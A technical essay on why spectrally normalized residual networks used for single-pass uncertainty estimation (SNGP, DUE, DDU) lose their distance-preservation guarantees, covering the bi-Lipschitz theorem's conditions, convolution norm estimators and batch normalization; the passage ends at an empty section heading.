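# Why spectrally normalized networks lose their distance-preservation guarantees

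## The guarantee and the conditions it needs

The hidden layers of an image-classifying neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and the output layer turns that vector into a probability for each class. A standard output layer scores an image by where its features lie relative to the boundaries between classes, so an image unlike anything in the training data still gets a high probability for one class if its features are far from every boundary. Uncertainty estimation methods aim to add a second number to each prediction, one that is higher for unfamiliar inputs.

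The usual remedy is to train several networks, called a deep ensemble, and treat disagreement among their predictions as uncertainty. This works well but takes several times as much computation as using one network. Faster methods run a single network once and measure how far a new input's feature vector lies from those of the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, SNGP. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at distinguishing the photographs from pictures of house numbers.

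SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) feeds the features into a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose variance is small near the training points and rises to a maximum away from them. SNGP approximates this model with a fixed set of random cosine functions. DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) also uses a Gaussian process, but summarizes the training set with a small number of learned reference points, called inducing points. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits Gaussian densities to the training features and treats low density as high uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) rates DUE and DDU level with deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and SNGP a little below.

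### Collapsed features in two dimensions

All three methods depend on the hidden layers keeping different inputs apart. Suppose the inputs are points (u, v) in the plane, and the training set has one example of class A at (−1, 0) and one of class B at (1, 0). The first coordinate is enough to separate the classes. The training objective does not reward keeping the second, so the network may well learn the feature map f(u, v) = (u, 0).

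The new input (1, 10) is ten units from the nearest training example, but its feature vector is (1, 0), the same as that of the class B example. SNGP's Gaussian process measures the similarity of two feature vectors at distance d as exp(−d²/2). Here d is 0, so the similarity is 1, and a noise-free Gaussian process gives a variance of zero, as it would for the training example itself. If the features had kept both coordinates, d would be 10, the similarity would be about 2 × 10⁻²², and the variance would be at its maximum. The output layer is the same in both cases, and improving it would not help because the second coordinate is lost before that layer.

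Feature collapse occurs when a network maps distinct inputs to the same or nearly the same feature vector. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) plotted it in trained networks in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the journal version of the SNGP work. They trained the networks on two crescents in the plane, one per class, and held out a separate cluster. An ordinary network placed the held-out cluster close to the training points in feature space. Replacing only the output layer with a Gaussian process left confidence high around that cluster. When they also normalized the hidden layers, confidence fell with distance from the training data, as intended.

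### From bounded branches to bounded distances

The Lipschitz constant of a map g is the smallest number K for which |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K |x − y| holds for every pair of inputs. It caps stretching and puts no limit on shrinking; a map that sends everything to one point has Lipschitz constant 0. A bi-Lipschitz map f has a limit on each side,

L1 |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L2 |x − y|, with L1 above zero.

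The lower bound L1 rules out feature collapse. The upper bound L2 prevents tiny perturbations of the input from causing large changes in the features.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input and equals the largest singular value of W. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has Lipschitz constant 1. The Lipschitz constant of two maps applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants.

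At every training step, spectral normalization estimates the operator norm of each layer's weights. If the estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient c, it multiplies the weights by c and divides them by the estimate; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. So c is a ceiling on the norm, and a layer's norm may be well below it when training ends.

On its own, a ceiling on stretching cannot prevent collapse. The residual block supplies the missing half. Such a block outputs f(x) = x + g(x), where x travels unchanged along a shortcut and g, the branch, is a short stack of ordinary layers. Suppose the branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with α below 1. For two inputs x and y,

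f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second bracket has length at most α |x − y|. By the triangle inequality the sum is no longer than |x − y| + α |x − y|, and no shorter than |x − y| − α |x − y|. Hence

(1 − α) |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (1 + α) |x − y|.

The branch can partly offset the shortcut, but it is too weak to cancel it. Stacking blocks multiplies their bounds, so L blocks have a lower bound of (1 − α)^L and an upper bound of (1 + α)^L. Liu and colleagues adapted this theorem, which underlies SNGP, from work by Bartlett, Evans and Long on near-identity functions. Their version also allows α = 1, but the lower bound is then zero and no longer rules out collapse.

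*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a different lower bound, 1/(1 + α), in an appendix. The branch g(x) = −αx is a counterexample. It has Lipschitz constant α, and the block becomes f(x) = (1 − α)x, which multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − α. At α = 0.9, a tenth of the original distance remains, while the printed bound would guarantee more than half. The error does not affect the paper's main result, whose proof uses 1 − α. The same branch also shows that improving the theorem's lower bound requires knowing more about g, since a stack of L such blocks multiplies distances by exactly (1 − α)^L.

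Liu and colleagues state the theorem for a distance that reflects meaning, such as the similarity of two sentences. However, the derivation subtracts a length in the block's output from a length in its input, so both must be measured with the same norm, and spectral normalization controls the ordinary Euclidean norm. For images, the theorem therefore applies to distance between pixel values. It does not establish whether pixel distance tracks familiarity.

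### What the proof assumes

Each step of the derivation leans on some property of the network:

- Input and output have the same number of dimensions. Otherwise x + g(x) makes no sense, and Smith and colleagues prove that no map into a smaller space can be bi-Lipschitz.
- The shortcut carries x unchanged. If it applies a matrix S instead, the 1 in 1 − α becomes the smallest singular value of S, which may be zero.
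- Every layer of the branch has a known cap on its stretching. Normalizing the convolutions does not settle this, because batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel, brings in a multiplier of its own.
- The operator norms are correct. If the true norm of each of two layers is twice the estimate, a branch that should have α = 0.95² ≈ 0.90 can have α = 1.9² = 3.61.
- The constant of the whole branch is below 1. A single layer may exceed 1 if another layer makes up for it; the product is what counts.

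The theorem also applies only to the chain of blocks. A layer before or after the chain needs its own positive lower bound, or it can collapse distances that the blocks would preserve.

The 2020 paper omitted the equal-dimension condition, and the 2022 version by Liu and colleagues added it to the proposition. The two-dimensional, crescent-type experiments in the 2020 paper were a favorable case because their network, unlike image classifiers, never reduces the dimension of its input. It first expands each input from 2 numbers to 128, then passes it through twelve residual layers of constant width.

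### Wide ResNet-28-10 and its nominal bounds

The natural test case is Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the network and dataset used in the main SNGP image experiments. Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced the architecture in 2016. The 28 in its name is the number of convolutions: one in the stem (the layer that first processes the image), two in the branch of each of the twelve residual blocks, and three on shortcuts. The 10 means that its residual blocks have ten times as many channels as those of the narrow network it widens.

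| Stage | Output (channels × height × width) | Numbers in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| Stem, one convolution | 16 × 32 × 32 | 16,384 |
| Group 1, four residual blocks | 160 × 32 × 32 | 163,840 |
| Group 2, four residual blocks | 320 × 16 × 16 | 81,920 |
| Group 3, four residual blocks | 640 × 8 × 8 | 40,960 |
| Final batch normalization and ReLU | 640 × 8 × 8 | 40,960 |
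| Global average pooling | 640 | 640 |

In each branch, batch normalization and a ReLU precede each of the two convolutions. The first block of every group changes the number of channels, so its shortcut needs a convolution too. Global pooling averages each of the last 640 channels over its 64 positions and passes the resulting 640 features to the output layer.

The network takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs 640, three of its shortcuts are not identities, and its final ReLU gives the same output for any two feature maps that differ only in their negative entries, so the theorem does not apply to it. The nominal bounds below are those the network would have if each of its twelve blocks met every condition and the theorem did apply.

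Liu and colleagues state the theorem for a branch with one weight matrix, where the coefficient c and the branch constant α are equal. A Wide ResNet branch has two convolutions, so α can be as large as c², which is 0.9025 when c = 0.95. With that value, the lower bound across twelve blocks is 0.0975¹², about 7 × 10⁻¹³, and the upper bound is 1.9025¹², about 2,200.

| Coefficient c | Ceiling on α | Nominal lower bound | Nominal upper bound |
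|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 9 | none | 10¹² |
| 6 | 36 | none | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

A lower bound of 7 × 10⁻¹³ is positive but close to worthless for uncertainty estimation. It allows two images at distance 10 to have features only about 7 × 10⁻¹² apart. Single precision, a common number format in neural networks, resolves differences of only about 10⁻⁷ near the number 1, so the computed features could be identical without violating the bound.

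This worst case would require all twelve branches to cancel the shortcut along the same direction, which presumably doesn't happen in trained networks. But any better preservation than the bound then comes from the trained weights, not from the guarantee. To get a lower bound of a tenth, every convolution would need an operator norm of about 0.42 or less, which lets a branch change a distance by at most 18 percent. Blocks that weak do little more than copy their input. Both SNGP papers warn that too small a coefficient pushes a block toward the identity and makes the network lose its ability to learn.

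### Coefficients above 1

In practice, c has been set well above 1. Liu and colleagues used c = 6 for Wide ResNet-28-10, and Smith and colleagues report that earlier work on distance-aware networks usually used values from 3 to 6. The ceiling on the branch constant α is 9 at c = 3 and 36 at c = 6. Then 1 − α is negative, so the theorem guarantees only that a distance is at least some negative number, which is true of any distance. The guarantee already fails at c = 1, where the branch g(x) = −x is allowed and a block with that branch sends every input to zero. The lower bound is therefore void in these models even before accounting for convolution norms or pooling layers.

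Large coefficients are used to preserve accuracy. Smith and colleagues trained a slightly modified Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and it classified 94.5 percent of test images correctly at c = 0.9, 95.8 percent at c = 3, and 95.5 percent with no spectral normalization. The SNGP recipe is to try 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keep the smallest value that preserves the original network's accuracy. Of these values, only 0.9 satisfies the theorem. Liu and colleagues suspected that their normalization controls the true norm of a convolution only loosely, and that batch normalization and dropout (randomly switching off units in training) rescale layers in unexpected ways. If so, a coefficient of 6 does not reliably bound a layer's actual norm, and neither would 0.95.

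Features need not collapse when the guarantee fails, because a branch constant below 1 is, as the 2020 paper says, "only a sufficient condition". For example, the branch g(x) = 36x has constant 36, but its block multiplies every distance by 37. Since c only sets an upper limit, a trained network may also have branch constants far below what c allows. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the methods perform well anyway. Liu and colleagues left open whether some other mechanism keeps the features apart. By 2022 they no longer defended strict distance preservation, which their journal paper calls "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. That paper treats c as a setting to tune on validation data.

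The distance-preservation claim is sometimes repeated without its conditions. Gillis and Trappenberg write in their 2026 survey that spectral normalization makes SNGP's features approximately distance-preserving, so that inputs far from the training data stay far away in feature space. They state no conditions on dimension, shortcuts or the coefficient, though they caution that uncertainty estimates from single-pass methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

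Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, first posted in December 2025, apply the idea to predicting wear in machine bearings. They keep more of the theorem, stating it for residual blocks, requiring α below 1 and setting c below 1. But they omit the equal-dimension condition, and their baseline network is a plain stack of six layers with 32, 32, 64, 64, 32 and 32 units. An identity shortcut cannot connect 32 units to 64, and the step from 64 to 32 maps into a smaller space.

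## Convolution norms estimated from reshaped kernels

Spectral normalization uses an estimate of each layer's operator norm. If the estimate is too low, the layer can stretch its input by more than c, and the bound on the branch fails without warning. A good estimate takes little compute for a fully connected layer, whose weights form an ordinary matrix. For a convolution, the matrix that multiplies the whole image is very large, so a common shortcut is to estimate the norm of a much smaller matrix instead.

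A convolution computes each output pixel from a small square window of the input, using the same weights at every position. A typical convolution in the first group of Wide ResNet-28-10 has 160 input channels, 160 output channels and a 3×3 kernel, so each output number is a weighted sum of 160 × 9 = 1,440 input numbers. Writing the weights for each output channel as one row gives the reshaped kernel R, a 160 × 1,440 matrix. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced spectral normalization in 2018 for networks that generate images, divided a convolution's weights by the norm of R.

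### Power iteration

Computing every singular value of R at every training step would be slow. Power iteration finds only the largest. It starts from a random vector u of length 1, with one entry per output channel, and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply u by the transpose of R and scale the result to length 1. The result, v, has the shape of one input window.
2. Multiply v by R. The length of the product is the current estimate of the norm.
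3. Scale the product to length 1 and use it as the new u.

Each round turns v further toward the direction that R stretches most. Suppose R has singular values 2 and 1, and u starts as an equal mix of the two corresponding directions. The first three estimates are 1.84, 1.988 and 1.9993. They approach 2 but never exceed it, because each estimate is the amount R stretches one unit vector, and the norm is the maximum over all unit vectors.

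Training usually runs one round of power iteration per step and carries u over to the next. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, rely on each step changing the weights only slightly, so that u stays accurate enough to reuse. They rescale the weights only when the estimated norm exceeds c, whereas Miyato and colleagues always rescaled, even when the norm was already small. Farnia and colleagues found that rescaling only above c made supervised training faster.

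One round per step probably causes only a small error once training is under way. If v is ten degrees away from the right direction, the estimate is at most 1.5 percent too low. Even from a random start, convergence is quick at first. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports that on random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices the estimate was on average 3.3 percent too low after 10 rounds and 0.14 percent too low after 100. With c = 0.95, the estimate can be 5 percent too low before the true norm reaches 1. The larger problem is that R is the wrong matrix, and more rounds would not correct that.

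### Why R is the wrong matrix

R maps one window to one output pixel. The convolution applies R at all 1,024 positions of a 32×32 feature map, and the windows overlap, so each input pixel contributes to several output pixels. Let T be the matrix that maps the whole input to the whole output. In the 160-channel layer above, T is 163,840 × 163,840. Storing all its entries in single precision, including zeros, would take about 107 gigabytes, while R takes less than one megabyte. The theorem is about distances between whole feature maps, so the relevant norm is that of T.

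For a k×k kernel with stride 1, meaning that the window moves one pixel at a time, the two norms satisfy

‖R‖ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ k ‖R‖.

The left side follows from placing the window content v that R stretches most in an otherwise empty image. When the convolution's window sits exactly over v, the output pixel is Rv, whose length is ‖R‖ times that of v. The other positions can only add to the total length of the output, so T stretches this image by at least ‖R‖. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves the same inequality by showing that R is a block of T, apart from the order of its columns, and a block cannot have a larger norm than the whole matrix.

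For the right side, let pᵢ be the window of the input x at position i. The squared length of the output is the sum of |Rpᵢ|² over all positions, which is at most ‖R‖² times the sum of |pᵢ|². Each pixel lies in at most k² windows, so the sum of |pᵢ|² is at most k²|x|². Taking square roots gives the factor k.

A larger stride reduces the overlap. If a 3×3 window moves two pixels at a time, each pixel lies in at most two windows along each axis and four in total, so the upper bound drops from 3 to √4 = 2. Grishina and colleagues prove that the general factor for a k×k kernel with stride s is k/s rounded up. With 1×1 kernels the windows do not overlap, and the norm of R equals the norm of the convolution.

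In Wide ResNet-28-10, the three convolutions on shortcuts are 1×1, so their true norm equals the norm of R. The other 25 have 3×3 kernels. The true norm can be up to three times the norm of R for 23 of them, and up to twice the norm of R for the two with stride 2.

Like power iteration, reshaping can underestimate the norm but never overestimate it. The combined estimate is at most ‖R‖, which is at most ‖T‖. If training scales a 3×3 convolution down to an estimated norm of c, its true norm is therefore between c and 3c, or slightly more than 3c if power iteration has not converged.

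### Where real kernels fall in this range

A kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine entries equal to 1/3 attains the factor of 3. Its R is a single row with norm √(9 × 1/9) = 1. Suppose the kernel is applied to a uniform image with circular padding, where windows crossing one edge continue at the opposite edge. Every output pixel is then the sum of nine equal pixels divided by 3, which is three times the input pixel. The true norm is therefore at least 3, and by the inequality it is exactly 3.

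Most networks instead use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. Windows at the border then contain fewer image pixels, so the true norm is slightly lower. It is 2.98 for a 32×32 image and 2.76 for an 8×8 feature map, the size in the last group of Wide ResNet-28-10.

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate that a k×k kernel with m input channels, m output channels and every entry equal to ε has norm εk²m, ignoring edges. The norm of R is εkm, so the ratio is again k, whatever the number of channels.

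At the other extreme, a kernel whose only nonzero weights are at the center of the window uses each pixel once, so the two norms agree. Between these extremes, the ratio of the norms depends on how strongly neighboring windows reinforce one another.

With random weights, the convolution's true norm is about 1.5 times the norm of the reshaped kernel R. Grishina and colleagues drew the entries of a 3×3 kernel with 512 input and 512 output channels from a standard normal distribution and measured a true norm of 135.6. A p × q matrix with entries drawn the same way has a norm close to √p + √q, which is about 90.5 for R.

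Farnia and colleagues measured the error in a small AlexNet, an early type of image classifier, that they trained on CIFAR-10 images altered to cause misclassification. With normalization by the reshaped kernel and a ceiling of 1.60, both of its convolutions ended with reshaped norms of 1.60, but their true norms were 7.72 and 7.45, or 4.8 and 4.7 times as large. The highest possible ratio for this network's 5×5 kernels is 5, so both layers were close to the worst case. Training may have driven the ratios up, because when only the norm of R is capped, training can still increase a layer's amplification by making its windows reinforce one another. But two layers of one network are weak evidence for a general tendency.

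R is one of four matrices made by flattening the kernel, and Singla and Feizi proposed bounding the true norm by k times the smallest of the four matrices' norms. Grishina and colleagues computed this bound for ResNet18, a more modern residual network, trained on ImageNet photographs without spectral normalization. For 3×3 layers with stride 1, the bound was between 1.12 and 1.56 times the true norm. The true norm is therefore at most 1.9 to 2.7 times the norm of R, depending on the layer, and the actual ratios may be lower.

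### A branch of two convolutions

At c = 0.95, the nominal ceiling of 0.90 on the branch constant α assumes correct norms. The reshaping error enters once for each of the two convolutions, so it is squared:

| True norm ÷ norm of R | True norm of each convolution | Ceiling on α | Lower bound factor 1 − α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.5, as for random weights | 1.43 | 2.03 | none |
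| 3, the worst case | 2.85 | 8.12 | none |

Any ratio above about 1.05 in both layers pushes the ceiling on α past 1. The upper bound also rises, so one block can stretch distances by a factor of up to 9.12 instead of 1.90. Guaranteeing α below 1 from the norm of R alone would require c below 1/3, and keeping the intended ceiling of 0.90 would require c ≈ 0.32.

The failure can be complete, as a small block shows. Its branch has one channel, circular padding and no biases. The first convolution averages each 3×3 window, so all its entries are 1/9. A ReLU follows, and then a second convolution with entries of −1/9, which averages again and flips the sign. Each reshaped kernel has a norm of 1/3, so the nominal α is 1/9, and the theorem would guarantee that the block preserves at least 8/9 of every distance.

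If the input is a uniform image of positive brightness t, the first convolution returns t everywhere, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the second convolution returns −t. The shortcut adds t, so the output is zero. The block therefore maps every such image to the same output, and spectral normalization with c = 0.95 would leave its weights unchanged. In a full network, the multiplier from batch normalization adds to this error.

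### Power iteration on the whole convolution

The remedy is to run power iteration on T itself. T never has to be written down, because the method uses only the products of T and its transpose with a vector. Multiplying by T means applying the convolution, and multiplying by its transpose means applying the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already provide. The vectors u and v become feature maps, and the three steps stay the same. This method accounts for stride and padding automatically. Farnia and colleagues use it, as do Gouk and colleagues in work on Lipschitz regularization.

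In the AlexNet experiment, the true norms of both convolutions then ended at the intended 1.60. The network reached 92 percent accuracy on the altered training images and 60 percent on altered validation images. With the reshaped kernel, the figures were 100 and 55 percent, which Farnia and colleagues attribute to overfitting by the insufficiently constrained layers. Total training time was between 0.98 and 1.11 times that of the reshaped-kernel method, depending on the network and training method. The increase over training without normalization varied more. Forty epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training on a ResNet took 547 seconds instead of 315, while a slower form of adversarial training took 3,300 seconds instead of 2,994.

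This method removes the factor of k but still approaches the norm from below. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, tested it on random kernels small enough to write T out in full and compute its norm directly, and the estimate was still too low after 100 rounds. An estimate slightly below the norm may be good enough for training with a margin such as c = 0.95, but proving that a finished network satisfies the theorem requires an upper bound on the norm.

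### Estimates from above

The Fourier method gives the exact norm for circular padding. With this padding, a convolution preserves the frequency of a wave pattern and changes only its amplitude in each channel. T therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The norm of T is the largest of these matrices' norms. For the kernel with all entries 1/3, the largest occurs at frequency zero, the uniform image, where the matrix is the single number 3.

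Sedghi, Gupta and Long used this decomposition to compute all the singular values of a convolution. The method is slow because each frequency needs its own singular value decomposition, and a 32×32 feature map has 1,024 frequencies. Delattre and colleagues (2023) report that one pass over the convolutions of ResNet18 took 185 seconds.

Gram iteration, the proposed alternative to power iteration, repeatedly replaces a matrix W with WᵀW instead of multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each replacement squares every singular value, so after a few repetitions the largest dominates the rest. The method then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes a root to undo the squaring. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared singular values. Because this sum includes the largest singular value and no negative terms, the estimate is never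 below the largest singular value of W. For singular values 2 and 1, the plain Frobenius norm gives 2.24, one squaring gives 2.03 and two give 2.001.

On the 2,000 × 1,000 random matrices, ten Gram iterations took 1.8 milliseconds and overestimated the norm by less than a thousandth of a percent. Power iteration, which approaches the norm from below, needed about 1,000 iterations and 104 milliseconds to get equally close. Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to all the frequency matrices in parallel, which reduced the time for ResNet18 from 185 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

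The certificate covers circular padding, but ResNet18 uses zero padding. In most layers the difference is harmless, because the two norms agreed within about 1 percent. But in one layer the result for circular padding was 4.39, while power iteration on the zero-padded convolution gave 4.41. Power iteration underestimates the norm, so the supposed upper bound was too low there, if only by half a percent.

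The 2024 paper by Delattre and colleagues offers two ways to close this gap. The first multiplies the result for circular padding by a correction factor that approaches 1 for large images. The printed factor appears too small, because the proof applies a theorem about sampled polynomials with only half the value it requires. The second runs Gram iteration directly on the zero-padded convolution by repeatedly convolving the kernel with itself. This gives an upper bound at every step and was the most accurate method in their tests on random kernels, but memory use rises quickly because the kernel grows from 3×3 to 5×5, 9×9 and 17×17.

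Grishina and colleagues bound the norm of T without depending on image size. They keep the kernel as a four-dimensional array, indexed by output channel, input channel, height and width, and use its tensor norm, which is the largest sum of all entries when weighted by one unit vector per dimension. The norm of T is at most k times this tensor norm. Because the tensor norm never exceeds the norm of R, this bound is always at least as tight as k‖R‖, the bound from the reshaped kernel.

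The tensor-norm bound was 1 to 4 percent above the true norm for random 3×3 kernels, and 1 to 43 percent above it for the stride-1 3×3 layers of the trained ResNet18. Computing the bound slowed training only slightly, raising the time for an epoch of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. However, the search for the four vectors can stop at a local maximum, which makes the computed tensor norm too low, and the bound may then fall below the true norm. The paper recommends several restarts when no good starting point is available.

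Delattre and colleagues compared training times for most of these methods in one setting. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose estimated norm exceeded 1:

| Estimator | Result compared with the true norm | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.4 |
| Gram iteration | never below, for circular padding | 31.9 |
| Smallest of four reshapings, times k | not below once power iteration converges | 38.4 |
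| Power iteration on the convolution | never above | 95.0 |
| Fourier method | exact, for circular padding | 6,750 |

Power iteration on the convolution seems to take far more computation here than in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues, perhaps because they ran only one round per training step. With Gram iteration, all the layers ended at the target norm of 1, with no loss of accuracy in this network. Test accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent without a penalty.

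The two groups disagree about how much memory Gram iteration needs. Grishina and colleagues report that it ran out of memory when they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Delattre and colleagues used it to train the same architecture on the much larger ImageNet images, in 782 seconds per epoch instead of 746. They derived the gradient by hand, which more than halved memory use for ResNet18, so the implementation may explain the difference.

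An estimate that is too high keeps the theorem valid but shrinks the layer more than necessary. If a bound is 43 percent above the true norm, a convolution normalized to 0.95 has a true norm of only 0.66. These errors compound across layers. For ResNet152, which has about 150 layers, Delattre and colleagues multiplied the layer bounds into one bound for the whole network. The result was about twice the reference value with Gram iteration and about 84,000 times the reference value with the four reshapings.

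Treating a strided convolution as if it had stride 1 also gives a valid upper bound on its norm, though the bound can be loose. A convolution with stride 2 computes a subset of the outputs that the same kernel would produce with stride 1, so its norm cannot be larger. For the first 3×3 convolution with stride 2 in ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues obtained 4.71 without accounting for the stride, and Grishina and colleagues obtained 2.80 with it.

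### Estimators in published code

The term "spectral normalization" covers power iteration on the reshaped kernel and power iteration through the convolution itself, and papers often do not specify which one they use. The DUE paper, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), does specify. It states that power iteration is exact for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. For larger kernels, DUE uses "an approximate method that lower bounds the exact method", taken from Gouk and colleagues, which runs power iteration through the convolution and its transpose. DUE thus avoids the factor of 3, but its estimate can still be lower than the true norm, so it cannot certify the bound.

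SNGP and DDU probably estimate their convolution norms in the same way. The built-in spectral normalization functions of PyTorch and Keras instead flatten the kernel and run power iteration on R. They also always divide by the estimate, so there is no coefficient c to set. Rebuilding SNGP or DDU with these functions therefore imposes a different constraint, even though both are called spectral normalization.

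Values of c are therefore comparable only between networks that use the same estimator. For a 3×3 convolution with stride 1, c = 6 limits the true norm to about 6 if power iteration runs on the convolution and has nearly converged, but the true norm can reach 18 if it runs on the reshaped kernel. If SNGP does use the convolutional method, its estimates should be only a few percent too low by the end of training, and most of the looseness that Liu and colleagues suspected would have to come from elsewhere in the branch.

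## Batch normalization, layer normalization and attention

Even with exact convolution norms, SNGP does not constrain the two batch normalization layers in the branch of a Wide ResNet block. One comes before each convolution, and both multiply each channel by a number that can be well above 1.

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, taking both statistics from the current batch of images. It then multiplies the channel by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. At test time the network may receive only one image, so the layer switches to running averages of the mean μ and variance σ² from training. For channel i, the output is

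yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where ε is a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero.

Everything on the right except xᵢ is now fixed. The means and shifts cancel when we subtract one output from another, so the layer multiplies the difference between two inputs in channel i by sᵢ = γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε). The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest |sᵢ|, because no difference can grow by more than this factor, and a difference that lies entirely in the channel with the largest |sᵢ| grows by exactly this factor. Gouk and colleagues give this formula in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) and conclude that anyone who constrains the other layers must constrain γ too.

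*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) instead gives the Euclidean norm of the whole list of factors, which is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If all 160 channels of a layer have a factor of 1, the layer only shifts its input and has Lipschitz constant 1, but the formula gives √160, or about 12.6.

### Large factors in the branch

At c = 0.95, the two convolutions of a branch can bring α to 0.90, so the product of the two batch normalization constants must stay below about 1.11 to guarantee α below 1. If one constant is 5 and the other is 1, the upper bound on α is 4.5.

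Batch normalization can make a residual block map different inputs to the same output, even when the convolutions have small norms. Suppose a block has one channel and 1×1 convolutions. The channel has a running standard deviation of 0.2 and γ = 1, so the first batch normalization multiplies by 5. The first convolution multiplies by 0.5, the second batch normalization by 1, and the second convolution by −0.4. If the shifts offset the means, a positive input x becomes 5x, then 2.5x, and finally −x. The shortcut adds x, so the output is zero for every positive input. The convolutions have norms of 0.5 and 0.4, so spectral normalization would leave them unchanged, and the nominal α, the product of these norms, is only 0.2.

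Factors this large occur in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured them in 15 Wide ResNets with an ordinary output layer and no spectral normalization. The largest factors were around 12, and 95 percent of the channels had a factor above 1. With a factor of 12 in both batch normalization layers and c = 0.95, the ceiling on α would be 130.

A branch's actual Lipschitz constant may be far lower. A channel with a factor of 12 matters little if the next convolution gives it almost no weight, or if the previous convolution passes almost nothing into it. The measurement covers only batch normalization, so it shows that the proof fails for these networks but not how much their branches stretch distances. The networks measured were also trained without spectral normalization, and spectral normalization can itself make the factors larger.

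### A constraint that cancels out

Suppose batch normalization directly follows a convolution without a bias, and someone divides the convolution's weights by a constant k. Its output z becomes z/k, the mean becomes μ/k and the variance becomes σ²/k². The normalized output is

γ (z/k − μ/k) / √(σ²/k² + ε) + β = γ (z − μ) / √(σ² + k²ε) + β.

The constant k now appears only next to ε. With σ² = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and k = 6, the scaled part of the output changes by less than 0.02 percent, because dividing the weights by 6 makes the batch normalization factor about six times as large, which cancels the division.

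*Mean Spectral Normalization of Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Automation* (2019) describes this invariance to the scale of the weights as the key property of normalization methods. Because of it, bounding this convolution's norm does not limit the function that the two layers compute together. The scale cancels only if the normalization statistics match the rescaled weights, as they do throughout training. Shrinking the weights of a trained network without updating its running averages would change the output.

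The order of the layers determines which convolutions lose their constraint in this way. In a Wide ResNet branch, batch normalization and a ReLU come before each convolution, an order known as pre-activation. The first convolution feeds into the second batch normalization layer, which cancels its constraint. The second convolution's constraint still has an effect because its output is added to the shortcut. Halving its weights halves the branch's output but not the shortcut, and no later layer can restore the balance because the next block normalizes only their sum. Spectral normalization therefore effectively constrains 12 of the 24 branch convolutions in Wide ResNet-28-10.

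The original ResNet design puts batch normalization after each convolution and before the addition. Spectral normalization then no longer constrains either convolution, so it does not limit the residual branch. The scale γ of the last batch normalization largely determines how strong the branch is relative to the shortcut.

This partly explains the high coefficients in SNGP. If half of the constraints have no effect on the function, c is a poor indicator of the branch's Lipschitz constant. Lowering c to 0.95 would limit the second convolution, but the first convolution and its batch normalization together could still stretch their input as much as before, because the normalization rescales the convolution's output.

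### Small factors on the main path

A factor near zero in a branch is harmless, since it only weakens the branch and brings the block closer to the identity. On the main path, where no shortcut runs around the layer, such a factor shrinks distances. If two feature maps differ by 1 in a channel with a factor of 0.01, they differ by 0.01 after the layer. The lower bound of such a layer is its smallest |sᵢ|, and a channel with γ = 0 loses all differences between inputs.

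| Position of the layer | Effect of a very large factor | Effect of a factor near zero |
|---|---|---|
| In a branch | the branch can cancel the shortcut | the block moves toward the identity |
| On the main path | the upper bound rises | the lower bound falls toward zero |

In Wide ResNet-28-10, the final batch normalization is on the main path. Some implementations also put the first batch normalization and ReLU of each group on the main path, before the shortcut and branch divide. Batch normalization multiplies a channel with a large running variance by a small factor unless γ compensates, so these layers shrink the channels that vary most. An upper bound on the factors does not prevent this shrinkage.

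### Capping the factors

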